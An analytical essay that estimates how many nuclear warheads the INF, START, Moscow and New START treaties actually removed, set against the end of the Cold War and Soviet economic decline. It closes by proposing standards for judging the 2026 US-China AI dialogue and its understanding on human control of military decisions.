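The smallest change to history that removes the treaty is a different Politburo decision on 26 February 1987. The Soviet offer at Reykjavik the previous October had tied intermediate-range missiles to strategic weapons and limits on SDI in a single package. At the February meeting, the veteran minister Andrei Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he thought it would be a step backwards, according to the record in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. The Politburo agreed. If it had kept the package together, there would very probably have been no INF Treaty that year.

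NATO's plans without a treaty are fairly clear. In its dual-track decision of December 1979, the alliance agreed to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, while offering to negotiate about them. The first missiles arrived in late 1983. Bernard Rogers, NATO's military commander until mid-1987, argued against the treaty in an article reprinted in the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988). He maintained that NATO had considered the deployment necessary even without the SS-20s, because its ageing aircraft could no longer be sure of reaching Soviet territory. By his count the United States and West Germany were giving up about 430 warheads, so the deployment was still at least 140 short of the 572 new warheads NATO had planned.

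The American government was also ready to add missiles. In April 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz told Gorbachev that if the SS-23 stayed outside the treaty, the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that in June the Pentagon proposed shortening the range of some Pershing IIs and giving them to West Germany.

Soviet plans are harder to reconstruct because the General Staff's archives remain closed. The Soviet Union had 252 SS-20 launchers with 756 warheads in August 1981 and was building sites for 81 more. By 1987 it had 654 SS-20 missiles, including reloads, and had recently begun to deploy the SS-23. Rogers put the Soviet loss at more than 1,550 warheads.

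Soviet planners were less likely to have allowed for an expected treaty in these programmes than in their strategic plans of the 1970s. After Reykjavik, Robert Gates, the acting head of the CIA, sent the White House an intelligence paper which said that Soviet military planners would rate the chance of arms control abolishing a whole class of weapons as "practically zero" (Gates, in *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates*). This was an American guess about Soviet thinking, but it fits Soviet behaviour, since Moscow was still deploying new missiles that the treaty would soon require it to scrap.

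The next table estimates how many warheads the treaty kept out of service in mid-1991. The Western plan includes West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads. The treaty did not cover them, but Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs.

| Assumption about the world without the treaty | Soviet warheads | Western warheads | Treaty effect |
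|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep what they had deployed in 1987 | 1,550 | 430 | about 2,000 |
| NATO also completes its plan | 1,550 | 640 | about 2,200 |
| Every missile that the two sides destroyed stays in service, fully loaded | 3,150 | 850 | about 4,000 |

The last row is an upper bound, because many of those missiles were reloads or spares and might never have had their own warheads. The likely effect is 2,000 to 2,200 warheads, perhaps somewhat more if the Soviet Union had kept deploying SS-23s and its new cruise missile. Even the lower figure is more than three times the roughly 600 warheads that SALT II can be credited with preventing by the end of 1986.

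All these rows assume that arms control stopped in 1987. If there had been no talks since 1979, the Western figure would probably be smaller. European governments wanted any deployment tied to negotiations, and some might have refused the missiles otherwise. An official quoted in the CIA's *INF Deployment* (1993) thought the missiles' military purposes "were never really clear and were always sacrificed to politics". Without any talks, the Soviet missiles would have stayed, few of the American ones would have existed, and the effect of arms control would be closer to 1,550 warheads.

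### Did other weapons take their place?

Like the strategic treaties, the INF Treaty did not require either side to destroy warheads, and each side could remove the warhead and guidance system before scrapping a missile. In 1990 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the United States was about to convert the Pershing II's warhead into an aircraft bomb, which could then return to Europe. The treaty's effect on deployed forces is therefore much better established than its effect on stockpiles.

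The class was also a small part of the Soviet arsenal. Rogers put it at 3 percent of Soviet warheads, and Gassert and colleagues give 3 to 4 percent of the existing arsenals. These shares fit the rough ceiling of 47,000 Soviet warheads for 1986, since 1,550 is 3.3 percent of that number, or 3.9 percent if the true total was nearer 40,000. Rogers added that almost all of the other 97 percent could hit Western Europe. The treaty therefore made West European cities hardly any safer from destruction.

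A critic could accept all this and still credit the treaty with a reduction, unless the two sides built other weapons to replace the missiles. There is little sign that the Soviet Union did. Its strategic force kept growing after 1986 at about the rate that American agencies had forecast before anyone expected the treaty. In 1988 it launched its second submarine dedicated to long-range cruise missiles, with room for up to 40, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s* (1988). Two such submarines would replace at most 80 of the 1,550 warheads. The treaty was not necessarily the reason for them, since American analysts had suggested as early as 1982 that Moscow might send cruise-missile submarines towards the American coast in response to NATO's deployment.

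Some Western officials wanted to replace the missiles lost under the treaty with submarine missiles, since the United States had already assigned more than 400 warheads at sea to NATO's commander. Giving those warheads more targets would not have enlarged the arsenal. Rogers thought they were a poor substitute because a Soviet radar operator could not tell whether a missile rising from the sea was one of NATO's or the start of an all-out American attack, so using one might bring a strategic response. He also objected to sea-launched cruise missiles as replacements, partly because governments would look foolish withdrawing nuclear weapons while bringing in similar ones.

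The Pershing II was the hardest of the missiles to replace. Soviet officials and Western peace campaigners believed it could reach its targets in 5 to 8 minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, American specialists doubted that it had the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership, but the Soviets never believed them. That fear helps explain why Moscow gave up more than three times as many warheads as the West did.

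Rogers drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. He thought the Pershing II made NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons believable, and that giving it up would weaken deterrence whatever the Soviet Union gave up in return. In briefing papers for a Senate hearing in February 1988, the CIA replied that NATO kept a broad range of nuclear and conventional weapons, and that rejecting a treaty the allies had endorsed would do more damage to the alliance. Rogers's objection concerns which side the treaty favored, so it does not cast doubt on the size of the reduction.

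### Would the missiles have gone without the treaty?

Three things besides the treaty might explain why the missiles disappeared: NATO's deployment, Gorbachev's change of policy and the strain on the Soviet economy.

The threat of the NATO deployment won an early concession. In December 1982, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe to 162, the number of British and French missiles, if the United States deployed none. Reagan had proposed the "zero option" in November 1981, under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. When the American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

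Rogers credits the continuing deployment with bringing the Soviet Union back to the table. Savranskaya and Blanton emphasise the stalemate, and cite the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired. The deployment gave Moscow a reason to bargain, because without it there would have been no Pershing IIs to remove, but it did not produce a treaty by itself. The Soviet Union accepted terms close to the zero option only under Gorbachev.

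Gorbachev had to overrule his own military to give up the SS-23. Soviet commanders supported removing the longer-range missiles, because they feared the Pershing II and expected their larger conventional forces to count for more in a Europe with fewer nuclear weapons. But they objected strongly to including the SS-23, a new missile that they had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's threshold. When Gorbachev agreed to include it in a meeting with Shultz in April 1987, he kept Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, out of the room until the subject had changed. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him a month later, after a West German amateur pilot flew through Soviet air defences and landed in the middle of Moscow. It still took six months of pressure to make the military accept the decision.

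The Soviet concession on the SS-23 missile was smaller than it looked. A Soviet document from October 1987 gives a modified version a range of up to 600 kilometres, above the treaty's 500-kilometre minimum, and its drafters advised against telling the Americans. Even so, Soviet leaders had to threaten officers with party discipline to get their consent, which would have been unnecessary if the missile was going to be scrapped anyway. That is good evidence of what Downs and colleagues call depth, the extent to which an agreement makes a state do something it would not otherwise have done.

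It is less clear whether Gorbachev would have scrapped the missiles without an American promise to do the same. He began cutting the armed forces in 1988 without asking for anything in return, according to the Center for History and New Media. The CIA (1989) expected his policies to bring the biggest changes in Soviet general-purpose forces since Khrushchev's cuts. In 1991 and 1992 the American and Soviet (later Russian) presidents withdrew most of their short-range nuclear weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty. Missiles such as the SS-23 and the Pershing II could easily have been withdrawn the same way.

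There are also reasons to think the missiles would have stayed until then. Gorbachev gave them up partly to get something in return, so he had a reason not to scrap them without a deal. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged him to settle INF separately as the best chance of a strategic treaty before Reagan left office. In December 1988 the CIA thought Gorbachev almost certainly would not cut strategic forces unilaterally, for political as well as military reasons, and the same reasoning could apply to the SS-20. Some Soviet officers also disliked giving up missiles in Asia while China, which the treaty did not bind, kept its own.

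The treaty's effect therefore depends on the date. In mid-1991, before any of the unilateral withdrawals, it was about 2,000 warheads. If there was an even chance that both sides would have withdrawn the missiles by 1995 without a treaty, the expected effect by then was about 1,000. A legal ban was also harder to reverse than a presidential announcement, which mattered once Russia wanted such missiles again.

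### After the treaty ended

In July 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it. American officials repeated the charge every year until 2018, when President Trump announced that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. China was part of the reason for leaving. The treaty bound only Washington and Moscow, and both had come to see it as a handicap while China and North Korea built missiles of the same range.

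Russia has since used its 9M729 missile, which can carry a nuclear warhead, in Ukraine. Reports from 2022 and 2025 had indicated this, and debris from strikes in early 2026 confirmed it, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Russia had developed the missile while the treaty was in force, so the treaty had lost some of its effect before 2019.

The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile within three weeks of the treaty's end, and in 2024 it sent a launcher to the Philippines for conventional missiles of the range the treaty had banned. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by the moratorium it had declared after 2019 on its own deployment of such missiles.

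The number of nuclear warheads has not risen with the number of missiles. About five years ago the American military predicted a significant increase in Russia's nonstrategic nuclear weapons, but Kristensen and colleagues find that this has not happened. The official American estimate of these weapons is 1,000 to 2,000, down from 2,000 to 4,000 fifteen years ago. New missiles do not necessarily mean new warheads, because nearly all of Russia's shorter-range launchers can fire either conventional or nuclear weapons, and Russia has used these launchers for conventional strikes in Ukraine.

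The evidence since 2019 only weakly supports the idea that the treaty was still holding down warhead numbers in its last years. It more strongly supports the idea that the ban restrained missiles, since both sides have now used or deployed types it would have forbidden. Neither finding is much help in judging the treaty's effect in 1987, when the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 warheads on missiles of this class. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all recently decided to enlarge their nuclear arsenals. Kristensen and colleagues link those decisions to Russia's modernisation and its nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, and the end of the INF Treaty may have played only a minor part.

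## Did the START treaties cause the cuts, or did the end of the Cold War?

The end of the Cold War caused most of the cuts. Washington and Moscow would very probably have retired thousands of strategic warheads in the 1990s without a treaty, because the rivalry was over and Russia could not afford the force it had inherited. But the Soviet Union slowed its weapons production in the late 1980s partly because it expected START I, and New START may have kept Russia's deployed force as much as 800 warheads smaller than it would otherwise have been. The treaties also made the cuts harder to reverse and much easier to check.

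### What START I required

The talks opened in 1982, and President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union broke up. The treaty took effect in December 1994 and gave each side seven years to reach its limits.

| Weapons | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Warheads on all of them, by the treaty's count | 6,000 |
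| Warheads on land-based and submarine missiles | 4,900 |
| Warheads on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 |
| Heavy land-based missiles | 154, with 1,540 warheads |

The last limit affected only the Soviet Union, which had 308 SS-18s, because the United States had no heavy missiles. The treaty also banned new types of heavy missile.

The counting rules for bombers let both sides deploy many more than 6,000 warheads. A bomber armed with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried. The first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although a B-52 could carry 20. The United States could therefore deploy the 3,000 cruise missiles it wanted and count only 1,500. Soviet bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as eight warheads each and could carry 16, but the Soviet Union did not expect to be able to fill its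 allowance.

| Source | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Norris and Cochran's count for 1989 | 12,477 | 11,540 |
| Soviet internal analysis of forces under START I | 8,336 | 7,380 |
| American officials' estimate of forces under START I | up to 9,500 | about 7,000 |

The two forecasts come from Soviet and American documents that the historian Cameron cites in *Negotiating Primacy*. Compared with 1989 levels, the treaty would have cut American warheads by 24 to 33 percent and Soviet ones by 36 to 39 percent. That was less than the 50 percent goal both governments had adopted, but more than Bunn had expected.

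### How American negotiators sought an advantage

Cameron argues that American negotiators used the language of stability to tilt the balance in their favour in START I, although the treaty is usually described as a mutual reduction that made both sides safer. They described large Soviet land-based missiles as uniquely destabilising, because they were accurate enough to destroy silos and were themselves easy targets. They gave much less weight to the growing accuracy of American submarine and cruise missiles, which also threatened silos.

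In 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, compared with 24 percent for the United States, which kept half of its warheads on submarines. Strict limits on land-based missiles therefore fell mainly on the Soviet Union. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." Soviet analysts calculated that the American proposals would break up their force without affecting the American one.

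The Soviet Union gave way on most of the main disputes, and Gorbachev complained that the American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". At Reykjavik in 1986 he agreed to halve the SS-18 force. In 1989 his government formally dropped the link between missile defence and cuts in offensive weapons. Moscow had wanted to ban sea-launched cruise missiles, but they stayed outside the treaty's main limits. Each side promised to deploy no more than 880 nuclear-armed ones, but the promise was not subject to inspection. Moscow won the right to keep mobile land-based missiles, though the treaty restricted where they could go.

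Cameron measures success against the two sides' opening positions, which can overstate a victory if a side opened with demands it did not expect to be met. The United States first demanded a ban on mobile missiles while planning two mobile missiles of its own. Reagan's advisers knew the position was not credible, but the administration kept it while seeking concessions elsewhere. Even so, the evidence that the talks favoured Washington is strong, because American and Soviet officials said so privately at the time.

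On this account, START I seems to have constrained the Soviet Union much more than the United States. General Colin Powell, Crowe's successor, said that the American force would be able to cover roughly the same targets after the cuts. Moscow had resisted limits on its most important missiles for years before accepting them, and it would have had little reason to resist if it would have made those cuts anyway.

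But Soviet officials also had reasons to make some of the cuts without American pressure. Foreign ministry experts thought missiles in silos were increasingly vulnerable and wanted to move warheads to submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. According to the CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Year 2000* (1991), the newest SS-18 was about twice as effective against silos as the model it replaced, so half as many could do about the same job. The analysts thought this was probably why the Soviet military accepted the cut.

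Gorbachev also needed money. He told colleagues in 1988 that his economic reforms could not succeed without a large cut in military spending, and in the summer of 1991 he hurried to settle the last disputes over the treaty before a London summit where he hoped to win Western aid. Economic weakness was one reason the treaty existed, so the two were not wholly separate causes of the cuts.

### Which causes acted when

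The arsenals began to shrink before START I took effect. The American stockpile fell by half between the end of 1989 and the end of 1994, and the number of deployed Soviet and Russian strategic warheads fell by about 3,500, or 30 percent. The cuts had at least five causes.

| Cause | When it acted | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation of a START treaty | From the late 1980s | Slower Soviet production before the collapse |
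| Soviet economic decline | Spending cuts from 1988, crisis from 1991 | Cancelled and delayed Soviet weapons |
| End of the rivalry | 1989 to 1991 | Cuts on both sides, including the American ones |
| Unilateral announcements | September 1991 to early 1992 | Withdrawal of most shorter-range weapons |
| Removal of weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | 1992 to 1996 | Fewer strategic warheads in the former Soviet force |

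The best explanation for why the American stockpile halved is that the United States had far less use for many of its weapons once the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, was falling apart. START I cannot explain the cut because it did not limit stockpiles. Soviet economic collapse cannot explain it either, because the American economy did not collapse.

The unilateral announcements are good evidence of how much the politics had changed since the mid-1980s. Soviet negotiators had tried for years to get strict limits on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles and failed. In September 1991, two months after signing START I, Bush withdrew the American ones from day-to-day service without asking for a treaty. Gorbachev replied the following month with withdrawals of his own and said that the Soviet Union would go down to 5,000 strategic warheads by the START count, instead of the 6,000 the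 treaty allowed.

According to another estimate in the CIA's collection, the Soviet military was short of food and fuel by December 1991, and the chief of the General Staff had asked the public to donate to a new military charity. The government could not have paid for another buildup like that of the 1980s. Strategic forces were better protected than the rest of the military, but spending on new strategic weapons had been falling since 1988.

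By the usual estimates, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan held about 3,400 Soviet strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. All of these had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. The Soviet and Russian count fell by a similar number, 3,500, between 1989 and 1994, but the two figures do not measure the same thing, because some of the warheads were still in Ukraine at the end of 1994 and Russia could keep some of those it received.

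START I also helped bring about these transfers. In the 1992 Lisbon Protocol, the three new states became parties to the treaty and promised to give up nuclear weapons. Russia then refused to let the treaty take effect until all three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Ukraine, the last to join, did so in December 1994, and START I took effect the same day. The three governments also had other reasons to give up the weapons, including American money, security assurances and the cost of maintaining missiles that Moscow controlled. The treaty probably sped up the transfers and made them more orderly, but the weapons might well have gone to Russia anyway.

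### What American intelligence expected

In December 1988, when the Soviet strategic force had about 10,000 warheads, the CIA and other US intelligence agencies projected how it would develop with and without START.

| Assumption in 1988 | Projected Soviet warheads |
|---|---|
| START in force | about 8,000 |
| No START, but good relations and hopes of a treaty | 12,500 to 15,000 by 1993, then no growth |
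| No START and poor relations | over 15,000 by 1993, about 16,000 by 1998 |
| The United States decides to deploy missile defences | over 18,000 by 1998 |

The analysts projected about 8,000 warheads with START because they expected its counting rules to leave out about 2,000 bomber weapons. Norris and Cochran count 8,032 warheads at the end of 1994. If the second row is the baseline, START I prevented 4,500 to 7,000 warheads.

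That would be a huge overestimate. The second row describes a Soviet Union that still existed and could still afford new missiles. In 1988 the agencies wrongly expected the economy to have little effect on strategic weapons until the mid-1990s, because the factories were already built and strategic offensive programmes were only about 10 percent of the military budget. Russia also reached the level expected under START almost as soon as the treaty took effect, seven years before the deadline, so the deadline cannot have forced the cuts.

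The period before the breakup is a better test of the treaty, because the Soviet economy was weakening but the state was still intact. If the Soviet force had grown steadily from 10,000 warheads to the 12,500 to 15,000 that the agencies expected within five years without a treaty, it would have reached about 11,300 to 12,700 by August 1991. The CIA's estimate from that month, published eight days after the signing, was about 10,500, or 800 to 2,200 fewer.

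The 1991 analysts attributed much of this to START. They reported that Soviet military leaders had for several years been adjusting their programmes to fit the limits, and that production and deployment of some new weapons had slowed. They thought the slowdown came mainly from decisions made in the late 1980s, especially preparation for a treaty that would let Moscow save money by not building above the expected limits. Economic disruption had reached some factories but had so far had little effect on strategic weapons. They expected the force to fall by 35 to 40 percent, from 2,400 launchers and 10,500 warheads to 1,400 launchers and 6,700 warheads.

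This is the best evidence that START I changed what the Soviet Union built, and it suggests the treaty had an effect before it was signed. But American forecasts had overestimated the pace of Soviet modernisation for many years, so part of the gap may be forecasting error. The Soviet leadership also wanted to save money, so it might have slowed production without a treaty, though perhaps by less. If START accounted for half of the gap, its effect in August 1991 was about 400 to 1,100 warheads.

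Bombers help to separate the two causes because START I undercounted their weapons, which rewarded countries for building them. In 1988 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to deploy 80 to 120 of its new Blackjack bombers by the late 1990s, but by 1991 they expected about 40. The treaty gave Moscow no reason to cut this programme, so lack of money is the likelier explanation. Cameron reports that the Soviet Air Force had supported generous counting rules in the hope of a larger role, then turned against the treaty in late 1991 when it saw that there would be no money for new aircraft.

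The agencies also expected the economy to become the main cause of cuts. They wrote that the Soviet economy could not sustain weapons production at the rate of the 1980s, and predicted that Moscow would cancel or seriously delay at least one of the five long-range missiles it had in development in 1991. They still expected Moscow to keep a large, modern force, because nuclear weapons mattered more to its status as its other strengths faded. But they allowed that a reformist government might settle for a smaller force meant only to deter attack.

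### Weapons that no treaty covered

No treaty limited shorter-range nuclear weapons other than the INF missiles, yet the number in the American arsenal more than halved between 1967 and 1986 and kept falling after the Cold War.

The United States had 8,772 nonstrategic warheads in 1986 and has about 200 now, a fall of 98 percent. The Soviet figure is much less certain. If the Soviet Union had about 47,000 warheads in 1986 and about 10,000 were deployed strategic warheads, the other 37,000 included nonstrategic, stored strategic and retired warheads. Even if only half of those were nonstrategic, the Soviet Union had more than 18,000 nonstrategic warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,794 today, which would be a fall of about 90 percent. Russian deployed strategic warheads fell by 84 percent between their 1989 peak and 2026.

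Weapons under no treaty therefore fell at least as steeply as weapons under several treaties. This is strong evidence that START was not necessary for deep cuts, but shorter-range weapons were easier to give up. Many were meant for a war in central Europe that neither army was still preparing for, while strategic weapons remained the basis of deterrence and, for Russia, of great-power status. The matching announcements of 1991 and 1992 were also a form of arms control, although neither side could check the other's compliance.

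### START II and the missiles Russia kept

Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads, eliminated every heavy land-based missile, and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, though submarine missiles could still carry several. The ban was meant to remove the incentive to strike first at silos that each held many warheads.

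The ban was again harder on Russia. The United States could meet it by taking warheads off its Minuteman missiles and giving up its 50 MX missiles. Russia would have had to scrap the core of its force, then either build hundreds of single-warhead missiles or accept a smaller arsenal. The Russian parliament delayed approval until 2000 and made it conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. In June 2002, a day after the American withdrawal from that treaty took effect, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

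Russia then built the kind of missile START II would have banned. The Yars, which entered service around 2010, can carry three warheads and be launched from silos or mobile launchers. Russia had about 207 Yars missiles in March 2026, according to Kristensen and colleagues. It also still has about 40 SS-18s on duty, a model that entered service in 1988 and can carry ten warheads. Their replacement, the Sarmat, may also carry up to ten and could go into as many as 46 silos. Russia planned to deploy it in 2018 but was still testing it in September 2024, when a test badly damaged the launch silo. In May 2026 Russia announced a successful test, the first known since 2022.

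Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 324 land-based missiles carrying about 892 warheads. START II would have limited each missile to one warhead, so its failure left up to 568 more warheads on land. The treaty would probably have reduced the total force by less than that, since Russia could have put more warheads on submarines or built more missiles.

Russia nevertheless went below START II's overall ceiling without the treaty. In 2010 it had about 2,600 deployed strategic warheads, while START II would have allowed 3,000 to 3,500. Economic pressure and the end of the rivalry led Russia to cut warheads, but gave it no reason to give up missiles that carry several warheads, which are a cheap way for a poorer country to keep pace with a richer one. If START II had survived, it would have changed the types of missiles Russia kept more than the number of warheads.

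### The Moscow Treaty and New START

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is the easiest case to judge. President George W. Bush had already announced in November 2001 that the United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade, and the treaty, signed six months later, used the same range. It had no counting rules or inspections of its own, and its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day it was due to expire. It therefore had almost no effect on the American force. Russia was shrinking its force anyway, and had pressed for a legally binding text mainly to get the American promise in writing.

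New START probably did more, at least for Russia. Russia's last declaration listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit of 1,550, so it probably planned around that limit. It also listed 540 deployed missiles and bombers, well below the limit of 700, so the launcher limit clearly did not hold Russia back.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage. If Russia would have deployed all of them without New START, the treaty kept about 800 warheads from being deployed. It had no effect if Moscow only wanted to match the United States, which was staying at about the same number. Russia's desire for parity and its promises to keep to the limits after suspending its participation in 2023 suggest the effect was well below 800.

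### The end of New START as a test

The expiry of New START on 5 February 2026 is a natural test of how much the treaty constrained the United States and Russia, and there is already some evidence of their intentions. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep the main limits for a year after expiry and decide in 2027 whether to continue. After the treaty expired, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said the United States had rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal". Russia has indicated that it intends to stay within the limits for now.

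Russia and the United States could both expand their deployed forces quickly. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia could increase its deployed force by 60 percent, or almost 1,100 warheads, by loading more warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. The strategic warheads they estimate Russia has in storage would be enough for an increase of only about 45 percent. The rest would have to come from another source, such as the 1,020 or so retired warheads that are awaiting dismantlement and still largely intact. The United States has about 2,000 warheads in its stockpile beyond the 1,670 deployed strategic ones, so it could at most roughly double its deployed force, if its missiles and bombers had room for them all.

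How long uploading takes depends on the weapon. Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, but loading its submarines fully could take months, and changing the number of warheads on its land-based missiles could take several years. Uploading was already a concern in 1988, when the CIA thought the Soviet Union might add a few thousand warheads in a crisis under START. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected that this would be slow, disruptive and possibly detectable.

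By the spring of 2026 there was no sign of a Russian buildup. The estimate of Russia's stockpile rose slightly, to about 4,400 warheads, mainly because Kristensen and colleagues revised their count of nonstrategic warheads after the American military published its own figure. Russia's modernisation of its land-based missiles was running late. In December 2025 the Russian military announced that it had loaded the last Yars missile into its silo at one missile field, but satellite images three months later showed that work had not begun at two silos there.

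It is too early to learn much from this. Putin's offer covers the first year, so an unchanged Russian force in February 2027 would show only that Russia had kept its word. If neither government promises anything after that, changes on submarines could appear in 2027 or 2028, but changes on land-based missiles would take until about 2030. The test needs to run for at least four or five years. Even that would be short compared with SALT II, for which American analysts expected most of the difference to appear only after the first four years.

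A rise in Russian warheads would not prove that New START had been holding Moscow back. Russia is at war in Ukraine, the United States is planning a large missile defence, and China is expanding its arsenal. Any of these could lead Russia or the United States to want more warheads. An unchanged Russian force would be somewhat easier to interpret, because it would suggest that Russia did not want more weapons despite having no treaty limit and several new reasons to build.

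The end of the treaty has also made the test harder to interpret. Under New START, each side declared its warheads and launchers twice a year, and inspectors could check them. Outside analysts used the Russian totals to estimate how many warheads each type of missile carried. With no new declarations since 2022, Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in their estimates to fall over time. If Russia added 100 or 200 warheads to existing missiles, people without access to classified intelligence might not notice for years.

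### What the treaties added to cuts that were coming anyway

START I made the cuts harder to reverse, even if the end of the Cold War would have produced most of them anyway. The treaty required each side to destroy or convert launchers under set procedures and let the other side inspect the result. The Soviet force had about 2,400 launchers in 1991, and Russia declared 540 deployed missiles and bombers in 2022. Many of the launchers would have gone without the treaty, but age alone did not force Russia to scrap them, since it has kept some SS-18s in service for almost 38 years. If Russia had kept more of its silos, it could now put more warheads back into service. The treaties made only the launcher cuts harder to reverse, because they let both sides keep the warheads they took off their missiles.

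The treaties also affected when cuts happened. Soviet production slowed in the late 1980s, before the economic crisis had much effect on strategic weapons, and the 1991 analysts linked the slowdown to START. Russia refused to bring START I into force until Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the governments involved a common date to work towards. If the transfer had taken another decade, warheads would have remained in Ukraine, whose relations with Russia later broke down.

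Inspection is the treaties' best-supported benefit, because Russian weapons that were subject to inspection can be compared directly with those that were not. In 2022, American officials had a declared total of 1,549 strategic weapons and the right to check it. For shorter-range weapons, which inspectors did not count, they had only a range of 1,000 to 2,000, so a planner preparing for the worst would assume 2,000.

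Arms control may also have given each side some confidence that the other was not secretly preparing a large buildup. The CIA's 1988 projections imply that good relations and the mere prospect of a treaty would leave the Soviet Union with 1,000 to 3,500 fewer warheads by 1998 than it would otherwise have had, but nobody could test this judgement about Soviet behaviour.

Recent experience suggests that some of this confidence can outlast the inspections. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the warhead limit in 2024. But without inspections, it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit all year, and it thought Russia might have gone slightly over at times.

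## What standard of success should agreements on AI be held to?

Governments should judge an agreement meant to slow AI against a forecast, published before it begins, of how fast AI would advance without it. An agreement meant to prevent accidents or misunderstandings needs a different test, such as whether the two sides warn each other when something goes wrong. The steps the United States and China took in autumn 2026 are meant to prevent misunderstandings and put no limit on AI, so rapid progress over the next few years would not mean that the steps had failed.

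### Five possible standards

People who disagree about whether an AI agreement could work may be judging it by any of five standards. The nuclear treaties include an example of success and an example of failure under each.

| Standard | A treaty that passes | A treaty that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Less capability than at signature | START I: both sides' deployed warheads fell | SALT I: Soviet deployed warheads rose from 2,550 to 6,700 in seven years |
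| Slower growth than without the agreement | INF Treaty: about 2,000 fewer deployed warheads in 1991 | Moscow Treaty: it repeated American cuts that Bush had already announced |
| The most dangerous kinds excluded | ABM Treaty: no nationwide missile defences | SALT I: no limit on MIRVs |
| Lower risk of accident or war | 1963 test ban, if it helped to settle the dispute over Germany | SALT II: it allowed more land-based missiles with MIRVs, which reward striking first |
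| Knowledge of what the rival is doing | New START: declarations and inspections | Moscow Treaty: no inspections of its own |

Some of these verdicts are disputable. For example, nationwide missile defences count as an especially dangerous kind of weapon only if they would have provoked a larger buildup, and the evidence for that is mixed.

The INF Treaty comes closest to passing all five tests, partly because it covered such a small share of the warheads. An AI agreement on a narrow subject, such as the use of AI in nuclear command, might do equally well without limiting the main competition.

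The first standard is a poor one for AI. A government can destroy a missile in front of inspectors, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes, and engineers would still know how to train another. To meet the standard, an agreement would have to make companies withdraw models that people already use, which neither of the pacing proposals discussed below would require.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

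The United States and China held the first AI talks in this series as part of their September 2026 trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), put the next round of the AI dialogue in November.

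In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the US-China dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication about AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found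 that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

The understanding on human control comes closest so far to ruling out a dangerous kind of system. It is probably shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because there is no sign that either government planned to let software start a major operation by itself. It also restates, in broader terms, a 2024 agreement between the two countries to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

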